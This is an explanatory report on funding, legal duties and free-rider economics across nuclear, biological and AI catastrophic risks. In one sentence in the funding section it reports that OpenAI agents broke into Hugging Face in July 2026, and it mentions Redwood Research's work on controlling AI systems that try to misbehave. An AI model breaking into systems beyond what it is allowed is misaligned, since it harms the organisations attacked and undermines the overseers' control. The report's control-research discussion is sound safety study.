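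Carnegie is the largest remaining private funder in the field. It has given over $160 million to nuclear work in four decades, or roughly $4 million a year without adjusting for inflation. That is about a quarter of what MacArthur gave a year.

The new money also comes with narrower purposes. In October 2025 Carnegie gave seven organisations a total of $3.2 million to study how technologies such as AI and satellites affect the risk of nuclear war. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists a $500,000 grant to the Arms Control Association and two partners for recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. That is more than the $400,000 a year the association used to receive from MacArthur, but it has to share the money and spend it on one project. MacArthur's grant was general support that could pay for rent or an extra researcher.

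### Existential risk studies

Some of the people in these counts belong to existential risk studies, the academic field that treats human extinction and global catastrophe as a single subject. Scientists had organised against particular dangers long before the field existed. People who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Most of the people involved in these efforts were volunteers with jobs elsewhere.

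SJ Beard and Émile Torres, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), date the start of the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had usually studied one threat at a time, whereas Bostrom looked at all of them together. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in the philosophy department at Oxford University.

At first the field was closely tied to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Early researchers worried about AI and biotechnology partly because they had high hopes for both. Few outsiders shared these hopes, and Beard and Torres think this limited how far the researchers could work with others.

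Effective altruism, which grew quickly after 2009, brought money and recruits to the field. Supporters of the movement helped found several more institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). They also gave money to existing groups and to policy organisations working on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Beard and Torres suggest that most scholars in the field may now be effective altruists who give great weight to the long-term future.

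Effective altruists choose causes by asking how important a problem is, how much progress is possible and how few resources it already has. The last question explains much of where their money went. AI safety and the worst biological risks had hardly any funding, whereas nuclear security had governments, old foundations and established experts. Even to a donor who thought AI and nuclear weapons equally dangerous, an extra million dollars therefore seemed likely to achieve more on AI. But MacArthur's departure weakened one of the reasons for leaving nuclear work to others, and donors influenced by effective altruism, such as Longview and Founders Pledge, have since funded it.

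More recently, researchers from earth science, disaster studies and public policy have joined the field. They tend to be less interested in a distant utopia than in how food shortages, climate change and weak institutions could combine to make a society collapse. Their work is harder to count, because a climate scientist who studies crop failures may be working on existential risk without using the phrase.

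The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, after 19 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of the oldest groups, switched from technical research to advocacy that year. By then AI safety no longer depended on either of them. According to the 2025 list, each had about 10 full-time-equivalent technical staff before 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute alone has five times as many.

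However, the growth has been in work on AI, not in the study of extinction risks as a whole. Most of the new groups test models or examine how they work, and their staff are not paid to compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics. There are now many more people who can judge whether a model is dangerous than people whose job is to consider which risk should get additional funding.

### Who pays for AI safety?

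Donors with fortunes from the technology industry have paid for much of this growth. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

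AI safety came to rely even more on Coefficient Giving after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because FTX's founder had been another large donor to work on catastrophic risks. In early 2024, senior people in the field described funding as dramatically concentrated in Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which could draw on something like $20 billion. Much of that money is for other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, so the total is a poor guide to its spending on AI. Its exact share of AI safety funding is hard to establish, partly because companies and governments don't publish comparable figures for their own safety teams.

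Redwood Research is a small non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. It helped to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). This outside check on OpenAI, one of the world's most powerful companies, therefore relied on one donor's support.

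Biosecurity depends on a few donors too. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the vaccine coalition CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation account for about four-fifths of foundation spending in the field, although some of the Gates money may be counted twice because the Gates Foundation also funds CEPI.

For AI, the next large source of money may be the AI companies. Stan estimates the next wave of safety funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two AI companies selling their shares on the stock market. That figure is doubtful, because it would come to more than $30 million a year for every person on the 2025 list, and the field could not hire or train people fast enough to spend it. Even a hundredth of that sum would be several times what foundations spend on nuclear and worst-case biological risks combined.

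Money that comes from AI shares is most plentiful when investors expect AI to advance quickly and profitably. It could shrink if a serious accident or strict new laws lowered share prices, and safety researchers might then lose funding just when governments most wanted their advice. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also tied to the success of an AI company. One of its first three programmes, "AI resilience", aims to support technical ways to reduce AI's risks.

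Older foundations are also starting to take an interest. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. At about $20 million a year, it is larger than MacArthur's nuclear programme was. Only part of it concerns existential risk, since the grants will also help protect power grids, water systems and hospitals from attacks that use AI.

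## Who has a duty to prevent each catastrophe?

Foundations that fund work on these risks can stop whenever they like, as MacArthur did, but a government that has ratified the Biological Weapons Convention cannot lawfully start making biological weapons. To separate duties like this from voluntary effort, we can ask four questions about each hazard: who can cause the catastrophe, who has the legal power to stop them, who has a duty to stop them, and who is accountable for failure. Many officials have only the power or only the duty.

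### Nuclear weapons

Nine governments can start a nuclear war. In the United States, the president can order a launch without the consent of Congress, the defence secretary or any general. Military officers check that the order comes from the president, but not whether it is wise. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but if they believed enemy missiles were on their way, they would have only minutes to decide whether the order was legal.

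In the 1940s President Truman kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, partly to keep it away from the generals. Once missiles could cross the world in half an hour, his successors had another reason not to share it. These are fair arguments for civilian control and for a quick reply to an attack, but much weaker ones for letting one person strike first, because a president planning a first strike has time to consult. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any nuclear first strike, but Congress has never passed their bill.

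The main legal duty to reduce the danger of nuclear war comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and in Article VI every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. The five nuclear-armed members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Their critics can reply that China is expanding its arsenal, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, expired in February 2026. The other four nuclear states would say that Article VI doesn't bind them, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

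The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's authority in advance, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The court did not rule on whether Britain had broken its duty to negotiate disarmament.

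The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mandate to help prevent more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but not to prevent war between the nine that already have them. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly diverting material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. They don't count American or Russian warheads. If they find a state cheating, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Those five are also the only nuclear-armed states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

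A president who ordered a needless nuclear attack could in principle be impeached or tried, and this might happen after a small exchange. But a war large enough to threaten humanity might destroy Congress too. Any useful accountability therefore has to come before an attack. Most of it would have to come from voters, who rarely base their votes on nuclear policy.

### Engineered pandemics

The legal duty to prevent an engineered pandemic has to be broad because nobody knows everyone who might cause one. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member state must not make or keep biological weapons, and Article IV requires it to take any measures necessary to stop others from doing so on its territory. A government that has no such weapons itself but ignores a terrorist laboratory within its borders is therefore breaking the treaty. Some states have not accepted this duty. According to the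 BWC Implementation Support Unit, Egypt, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Israel and Djibouti have done neither.

The treaty has no inspectors, so members mostly have to trust one another's word that they are complying. In the year with the most submissions, 113 states sent in the annual report expected of every member, and roughly two in five members did not. Members can also report on their own compliance at the conferences they hold every five years. In 2022, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the only states in the Middle East to do so.

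A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate. Russia did this in 2022, complaining about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted against an investigation. The United States and its allies considered the complaint baseless. But if they had evidence that Russia was cheating, Russia could veto an investigation.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. Richard Guthrie, who wrote this series of daily reports, has followed these meetings since 2006. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to check because outsiders couldn't tell a successful secret programme from the absence of one.

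### The Working Group's last week

Diplomats began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. The treaty's members tried again in 2022, setting up a Working Group that can consider verification among other subjects. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the result. It missed its first chance to finish in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), and met again in February and August 2026. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's final session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

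By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates their progress because the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes, such as how far decisions under the new arrangements should need consensus. The agreement is also provisional, since no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted if the group doesn't adopt the whole report.

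Delegates spent much of the August session on wording. They had to settle whether an earlier request for information "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years, an ambiguity that existed only in the English version. Other problems were more deliberate. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also questioned the words "legally binding" in the text on verification. On the first day, delegations refused in the formal meeting to accept paragraphs they had already agreed to informally. The Brazilian chair, visibly frustrated, sent everyone home early to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

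Even with a success in December, the treaty would still have no inspectors. The draft would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but leave verification for a further working group to discuss. The members would then consider the report at their conference in 2027. The chair has warned that some decisions may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless the group finds a way to put them into effect immediately.

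Failure could be worse than a delay. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie, in his personal reflections for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it might be a good basis for investigating an attack, but it would give investigators less reason to visit a laboratory before an attack.

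### Pandemic law and laboratory rules

In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded a pandemic agreement that covers outbreaks of any origin, including engineered ones. It imposes no duties yet. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reports that states can't ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

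A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Three more rounds are due between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing. Even once the annex is finished, the WHO will have no power to change a country's laws or order a lockdown. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

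A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens answers mainly to its own government. In the United States, it must register with a federal agency to possess any pathogen or toxin on an official list, and officials can inspect it and suspend its registration. A list works well for known diseases such as anthrax, but less well for a pathogen that nobody has made yet. Rules for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous have had a separate and difficult history.

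Checking who orders synthetic DNA is another way to catch a new pathogen early. A *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that new US rules on such orders have drawn "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. But a careful attacker could ask one company's AI model for advice, order DNA from a second company and buy materials from a third. Each company might see only a slightly odd customer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises work by RAND researchers, who conclude that the pattern would become clear only if somebody combined what each company saw, and that no single organisation can provide the system for doing this.

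Nobody has filled that gap because it lies between biosafety inspectors, who have no authority over chatbots, and AI regulators, who don't license laboratories. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially where they affect biological weapons.

### Advanced AI

A frontier developer can both create a dangerous model and decline to release it. The leading companies have written safety policies that list dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards each ability requires. These policies are useful, but each company can change its own. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have a hard time competing without this exception,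 but it applies just when a public commitment would be most valuable.

The European Commission has stronger powers than those in any developer's policy. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

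These powers depend on the European market, so they are much harder to apply to a company that trains a model in California and uses it only inside its own offices. That is a serious limitation if the danger is losing control of a system before anyone sells it. The Act also allows the Commission to order a withdrawal but does not require it to do so whenever a model reaches a particular level of danger.

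American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns some voluntary promises into duties, but the companies still decide what to promise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is mainly about transparency and reporting. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

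Government testers have expertise in AI but no power of their own to block a model's release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release because companies agree to let them. If they found something alarming, they could tell the company and their own governments. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

The table puts the answers for the three hazards side by side.

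| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause it? | Nine governments; in the United States, the president alone can give the order | An unknown number of states, groups and laboratories | Frontier developers, and anyone who misuses a capable model |
| Who may stop them? | The leaders themselves; legislatures, by changing the law; officers, if an order is illegal | National governments; the Security Council can investigate a state | Developers; the European Commission, for models on the EU market |
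| Who must? | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must negotiate disarmament in good faith | Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention, on its own territory | Developers must reduce large-scale risks under EU law, and mainly disclose them under US state laws |
| Who answers for failure? | Leaders, to their voters and legislatures; no court has found a state in breach of the disarmament duty | A laboratory, to its national regulator; a state, to a Security Council with five vetoes | Developers, through fines |

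### Who is responsible for all three?

The Security Council is the only body in the table with a formal role in both nuclear and biological risk, and the UN Charter gives it primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. But any of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can block it from acting. Two of them, the United States and China, are also home to most of the leading AI companies.

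In 2022 the US Congress came close to making one national body responsible for global catastrophic risk as a whole. A Senate bill introduced that June directed the president to set up an interagency committee on the subject and to assess the danger, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. *Senate Report 117-254*, on the same bill, still described such a committee in December. The version that became law on 23 December, as part of a larger defence act, left out the committee and gave the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

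The U.S. Code requires those two officials to report to four congressional committees within a year and every ten years after that. Congress asked for expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also told the officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal emergency plans, but none of these requirements obliges anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

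RAND published its assessment in 2024, after the first deadline had passed, and the next report is due by December 2033. Ten years is a good interval for supervolcanoes, since Willis and colleagues expect a supereruption about once every 15,000 years, but it is far too long for AI. The same researchers could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change in the coming decade, which seems a good reason to reassess it sooner.

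Their assessment also shows how little the two officials could do to make a catastrophe less likely. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list reducing international tensions and the number and power of the weapons. For AI, they list building safe systems, or pausing development until safety protocols exist. FEMA can stockpile food, but it can't negotiate with Russia or make OpenAI pause development. Under "response and recovery" for AI, the researchers write that planning is not applicable because they are too unsure what form the catastrophe would take.

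The researchers address their recommendations to "the United States and other countries" without making any particular office responsible for carrying them out. They recommend developing plans when there is adequate evidence about a risk, which makes sense for spending on asteroid defence. But they rate the evidence on engineered pathogens and advanced AI as poor, so applying this recommendation strictly could mean having no plan for those risks until after the first disaster. To their credit, they also recommend adapting plans to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

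Another way to bring hazards together is a national risk register, which lists the main dangers to a country and estimates how likely and how bad each one is. The nearest American equivalent, FEMA's National Risk Index, covers natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, so it omits all three hazards in the table. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that FEMA had only partly followed leading practices for risk assessment in building and running the index. The federal government's annual preparedness report, *2024 NPR* (2024), refers readers to three other documents for international and homeland security threats.

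Britain's National Risk Register is broader, covering pandemics and attacks with nuclear or biological weapons. Under the British system, each major risk has a lead department, such as the health department for a pandemic, so Parliament knows which minister to question. AI fits this system less well because the government treats it largely as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that it analyses separately from sudden emergencies. The register also covers only the next few years and uses a reasonable worst case for each danger. This helps local councils plan for a flood or a flu pandemic, but it almost inevitably excludes human extinction.

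### Many hands and organised irresponsibility

Political theorists call the difficulty of finding one responsible person in an arrangement like this the *problem of many hands*. In 1980 Dennis Thompson described how it arises in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each official may have done something small, on someone else's advice, and may honestly believe the outcome would have been the same without them. Thompson thought we should still judge officials individually, for what each of them did or failed to do.

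His account describes the AI column fairly well. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen. The developer and government testers had both tested the model, a DNA company had screened the order, and a regulator had read the developer's safety plan. The terrorist is plainly guilty, but the others may all have done their jobs properly, and it would be hard to say which of them should have prevented the attack.

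The problem of many hands poorly describes an American nuclear launch, where one person gives the order and any survivors would know whom to blame. It better describes how the weapons came to exist, since generations of engineers, legislators and voters had a part in that. With an engineered pandemic, the difficulty may be the reverse, because one person could cause the outbreak and investigators might never identify them.

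The German sociologist Ulrich Beck went further in the late 1980s with the idea of *organised irresponsibility*. He argued that modern societies have more safety rules and experts than any before them, yet often can't hold anyone liable for the largest dangers. He blamed the rules themselves, because the law looks for one culprit who caused one harm. Beck's example was a Bavarian town polluted with lead and arsenic. Nobody denied the pollution, but the case against one of several nearby glassworks failed because it was impossible to prove whose emissions had done the damage. Each additional polluter made all of them harder to prosecute.

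The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the best example of this in the table. Its members have accepted a strict duty, they meet regularly and many submit reports, but a state that cheats need not expect to be inspected. The American law of 2022 is another example, because every official it names could comply in full while the risk kept rising. The Marshall Islands' cases also resemble the Bavarian one in that the judges found a legal reason not to decide whether anybody had done wrong.

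But Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" doesn't fit every case in the table. The European Commission knows which company to fine if a developer ignores its duties, and a laboratory can lose its registration. The phrase could also describe almost any regulated danger that remains dangerous, so it doesn't help us tell a weak safety system from one that is working on a difficult problem.

Thompson and Beck were mainly interested in blame for harm that has already happened, which is useless for extinction. A better test is whether somebody can lose money, a licence or a job for neglecting precautions before a catastrophe happens. AI developers selling in Europe have faced such penalties since August 2026, at least on paper, and registered American laboratories face them too. The only comparable risks for a president are losing an election and being impeached. A government that neglects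 its duties under the Biological Weapons Convention risks little more than criticism from other members, some of which have not submitted their own reports.

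## Why do people and states leave the work to others?

Governments can neglect their duty to prevent a catastrophe at little risk to themselves, and neglect saves them money. If other countries do the work, those that neglect it are just as safe.

Economists call a benefit that everyone receives, whether or not they helped provide it, a *public good*. Benefiting from one while leaving others to provide it is *free-riding*. Preventing human extinction is about as pure a public good as there is. Norway can't prevent extinction for Norwegians alone, and protecting Norwegians doesn't reduce the protection anyone else gets. People not yet born benefit too. *Global Public Goods* (2023), a paper on a shared system for observing the Earth, includes future generations in its definition: all countries have equal access to the good, and providing it doesn't limit later generations' benefit from it.

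According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people have a reason not to contribute when what they receive depends mainly on others, they would lose more than they gain by contributing, and their decision has little effect on anyone else's. If a few people contribute anyway, the rest benefit without contributing. If everyone reasons this way, nobody produces the good and everyone is worse off.

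### Small groups and large groups

David Hume described the problem in 1739–40. Two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, but a thousand can't, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

The economist Mancur Olson (2008) explains why group size matters so much in his encyclopedia entry *collective action*, which summarises a theory he first published in 1965. Suppose an industry has two large firms, and both would profit from a tax loophole. Each firm gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Each would also notice if the other stopped, so they have a reason to bargain. A member's share of the benefit from its own effort falls to a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million, where nobody would notice if one member did nothing. Olson called groups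 of this size "latent". Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed all have common interests, but few of them belong to organisations that promote them.

A large group can still organise if it has what Olson called *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For example, some trade unions make membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer their members journals and insurance. Governments similarly use compulsory taxes to make people contribute.

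Everyone alive is at risk from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI, so those who would benefit from prevention form the largest possible latent group. The companies that profit from advanced AI are few and have a great deal at stake. Olson's theory therefore predicts that they will organise to protect their business more effectively than the public organises to protect itself. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI, yet the White House accord is voluntary. This is consistent with Olson's theory, but the fear of falling behind China could also explain why the accord has no legal force.

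The theory also helps explain why specialists do so much of the work. An AI safety researcher receives a salary, which is a selective incentive, whereas a worried accountant who spends her evenings on the same problem gets only a tiny improvement in her own safety.

### A $1 billion programme

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of everyone dying this year by one in a million. Suppose also that a life is valued at $10 million. Governments derive such figures from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. The programme is then worth $10 to each person, which is a millionth of $10 million.

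| Who decides | People they count | Gain if the risk falls by one in a million | Gain if it falls by one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | $10 | $1 |
| A small state | 5 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| A large state | 340 million | $3.4 billion | $340 million |
| The whole world | 8.2 billion | $82 billion | $8.2 billion |

A small state that considers only its own citizens should decline, because it would spend $1 billion to gain $50 million. A state the size of the United States should pay even if nobody else helps, because it would gain more than three times what it spends, even counting only its own citizens, who are about 4% of the people it protects. The world figure is generous, since people in poor countries can't afford to pay as much for safety as Americans can. But at $1 million a life, the world would still gain $8.2 billion.

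The whole programme would give each American $10 worth of safety, but an individual still has little reason to donate. A $10 donation funds a hundred-millionth of the programme, which gives the donor about a hundred-thousandth of a cent's worth of extra safety. Yet the same person should welcome a $2.94 tax on every American to fund the whole programme, because they would get the full $10 worth of safety in return.

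The large state's decision depends heavily on how well the programme works. If it cuts the risk by one in ten million instead, the United States should decline, because it gains only $340 million, less than the programme costs. The world would still gain eight times the cost. The United States breaks even at a cut of about one in 3.4 million, but nobody can measure differences that small for an event that has never happened.

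Estimates of the existing danger vary too widely to settle the matter either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an annual extinction risk of 0.00016% from superforecasters and 0.00385% from domain experts. To cut annual risk by one in a million, a programme would have to remove more than 60% of the danger on the first estimate but less than 3% on the second. Both estimates seem to cover only some causes of extinction, since the superforecasters' estimate of 1% by 2100 for all causes works out at about 0.013% a year. A programme aimed at a single hazard therefore has much less risk to remove than the all-cause figure suggests.

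Small states could also share the cost. Thirty countries of 5 million people each would together gain $1.5 billion, so each could pay $33 million for a benefit of $50 million. However, an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that the contributors can't punish free riders by stopping work, because they would lose their own protection too. Large states have a similar problem. If the United States and China would each gain even from paying alone, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other pays first.

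### People who are not yet born

The example includes only people alive this year. Later generations would benefit too, but they can't pay, vote or bargain, so their interests count only as far as people alive today care about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls climate change worse than a free-rider problem. Free riders harm themselves as a group, so they would all gain from an enforceable agreement. But a generation that passes the harm from its emissions to its grandchildren isn't worse off, so it has no selfish reason to make such an agreement. The problem is less extreme for existential risk, because a catastrophe this year would kill the people who failed to prevent it. Existential risk becomes more like climate change when the danger arrives late, for example if scientists publish a technique that only becomes dangerous in sixty years.

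The danger itself may also discourage people from investing in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people care about their descendants. Someone who may die young can still leave money to their children, so their own risk of death doesn't necessarily make them value the future less. But extinction would leave no children to inherit. If the annual chance of extinction is 0.1%, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving for fifty years, but at 1% a year the chance is about 60%. A project that would produce benefits in fifty years is worth much less in the second case, even though the world needs protection more. This could explain why societies put off slow work such as building international institutions, but it is a poor explanation for refusing the $1 billion programme, which would reduce the risk immediately.

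### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution is enough to justify more government spending on preventing extinction. Philosophers who want this spending often appeal instead to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley consider that appeal unnecessary, and also unwise in a democracy. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice today is justified for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would never accept that.

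They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. By this estimate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

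Shulman and Thornley then propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, AI safety research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

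Shulman and Thornley assert the 0.1-point cut without deriving it. They say that a full defence would take more space than they have, and ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, and call this a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, though, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so the United States would lose money if the true figure were 0.05. The required cut is only about a twentieth of the danger on Ord's estimates. But if the danger were a sixth of what he thinks, which is roughly the ratio of the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk to the experts', the same measures would have to remove about a third of it.

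They can fairly reply that their other assumptions are deliberately harsh. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, a cut of 0.025 points is enough. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than twenty times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's argument is most convincing for pandemics, which account for over nine-tenths of the costs they itemise. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Reducing it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation relies on past pandemics rather than a forecast of something unprecedented, although the one-fifth reduction is a guess. Estimates of the benefit for nuclear war and AI depend much more on judgement, and Shulman and Thornley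 acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

If they are even roughly right, free-riding between countries can't be the main reason the United States spends so little, because the spending would pay for itself without foreign help. By contrast, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for one country on their cautious figures, but a coalition could share the cost.

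Within a country, someone still has to persuade the government to act, and that work is itself a public good. Shulman and Thornley write that a safer world is in many people's self-interest but "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest". They also blame the psychological barriers that Wiener describes. A good cost-benefit ratio may help a civil servant choose between projects, but it is unlikely to excite many voters.

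Some kinds of safety also can't be bought. If one country fails to pay for vaccine research, another can pay instead, but AI companies can't hold back a dangerous model that a rival refuses to hold back. Shulman and Thornley note that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the ones most likely to go ahead. A risk that depends on restraint can therefore be as bad as the least careful company makes it, even if all the others hold back.

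### Cassandra's Curse

The example also assumes that people know how dangerous the situation is. In practice, most of them have to rely on experts, and the economist Philippe Colo argues in *Cassandra's Curse* (2021) that free-riding can make experts impossible to believe. The title refers to a Greek myth in which Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra true prophecies but cursed her so that nobody would believe them.

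In his model, an expert advises several countries that emit greenhouse gases. Each country gains from its own emissions but suffers from the total. The expert knows how severe the damage will be, while the countries know only the range of possible damage. She can't prove what she knows, perhaps because it comes from a computer model that only specialists understand. She has no private interest and wants the best outcome for everyone together.

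The conflict arises because each country counts only the damage to itself, while the expert counts the damage to all of them. In the simplest version, a country that expects damage of severity *ω* emits 1/*ω*. If there are *N* countries, the expert wants each to emit only 1/(*Nω*). She therefore wants them to act as if the damage were *N* times as severe as it is, and the easiest way to achieve that is to exaggerate. The countries realise this and discount what she tells them.

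Suppose the severity could be anything from 1 to 10, so that countries without advice expect 5.5. If there are six countries and the expert learns that the true severity is only 1, she wants them to act as if it were 6, which is still more than they expect. She therefore has a reason to sound the alarm whatever she has learned, so the countries learn nothing from it. With only two countries, she would want them to act as if a severity of 1 were 2, and would have some reason to reassure them. A warning could then be informative, because she wouldn't always want to give one.

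In Colo's general result, no information passes if the number of countries, *N*, is at least ½(1 + *b*/*a*), where *a* is the mildest case and *b* the worst. When the worst case is ten times the mildest, six countries are enough to prevent any information from passing. With fewer countries, the warning may still fail.

*Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) extends the model to a wider range of problems. It finds that warnings are most likely to fail when there are many contributors, when each suffers little of the harm, and when there is little uncertainty about how bad the harm is. Large environmental problems tend to meet all of these conditions, while the three hazards meet them less consistently. Billions of people share the risk from AI, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and only nine governments have nuclear weapons. Estimates of the harm from AI also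 span a very wide range. The model therefore implies that warnings are more likely to fail with the public than with the people who control the technology.

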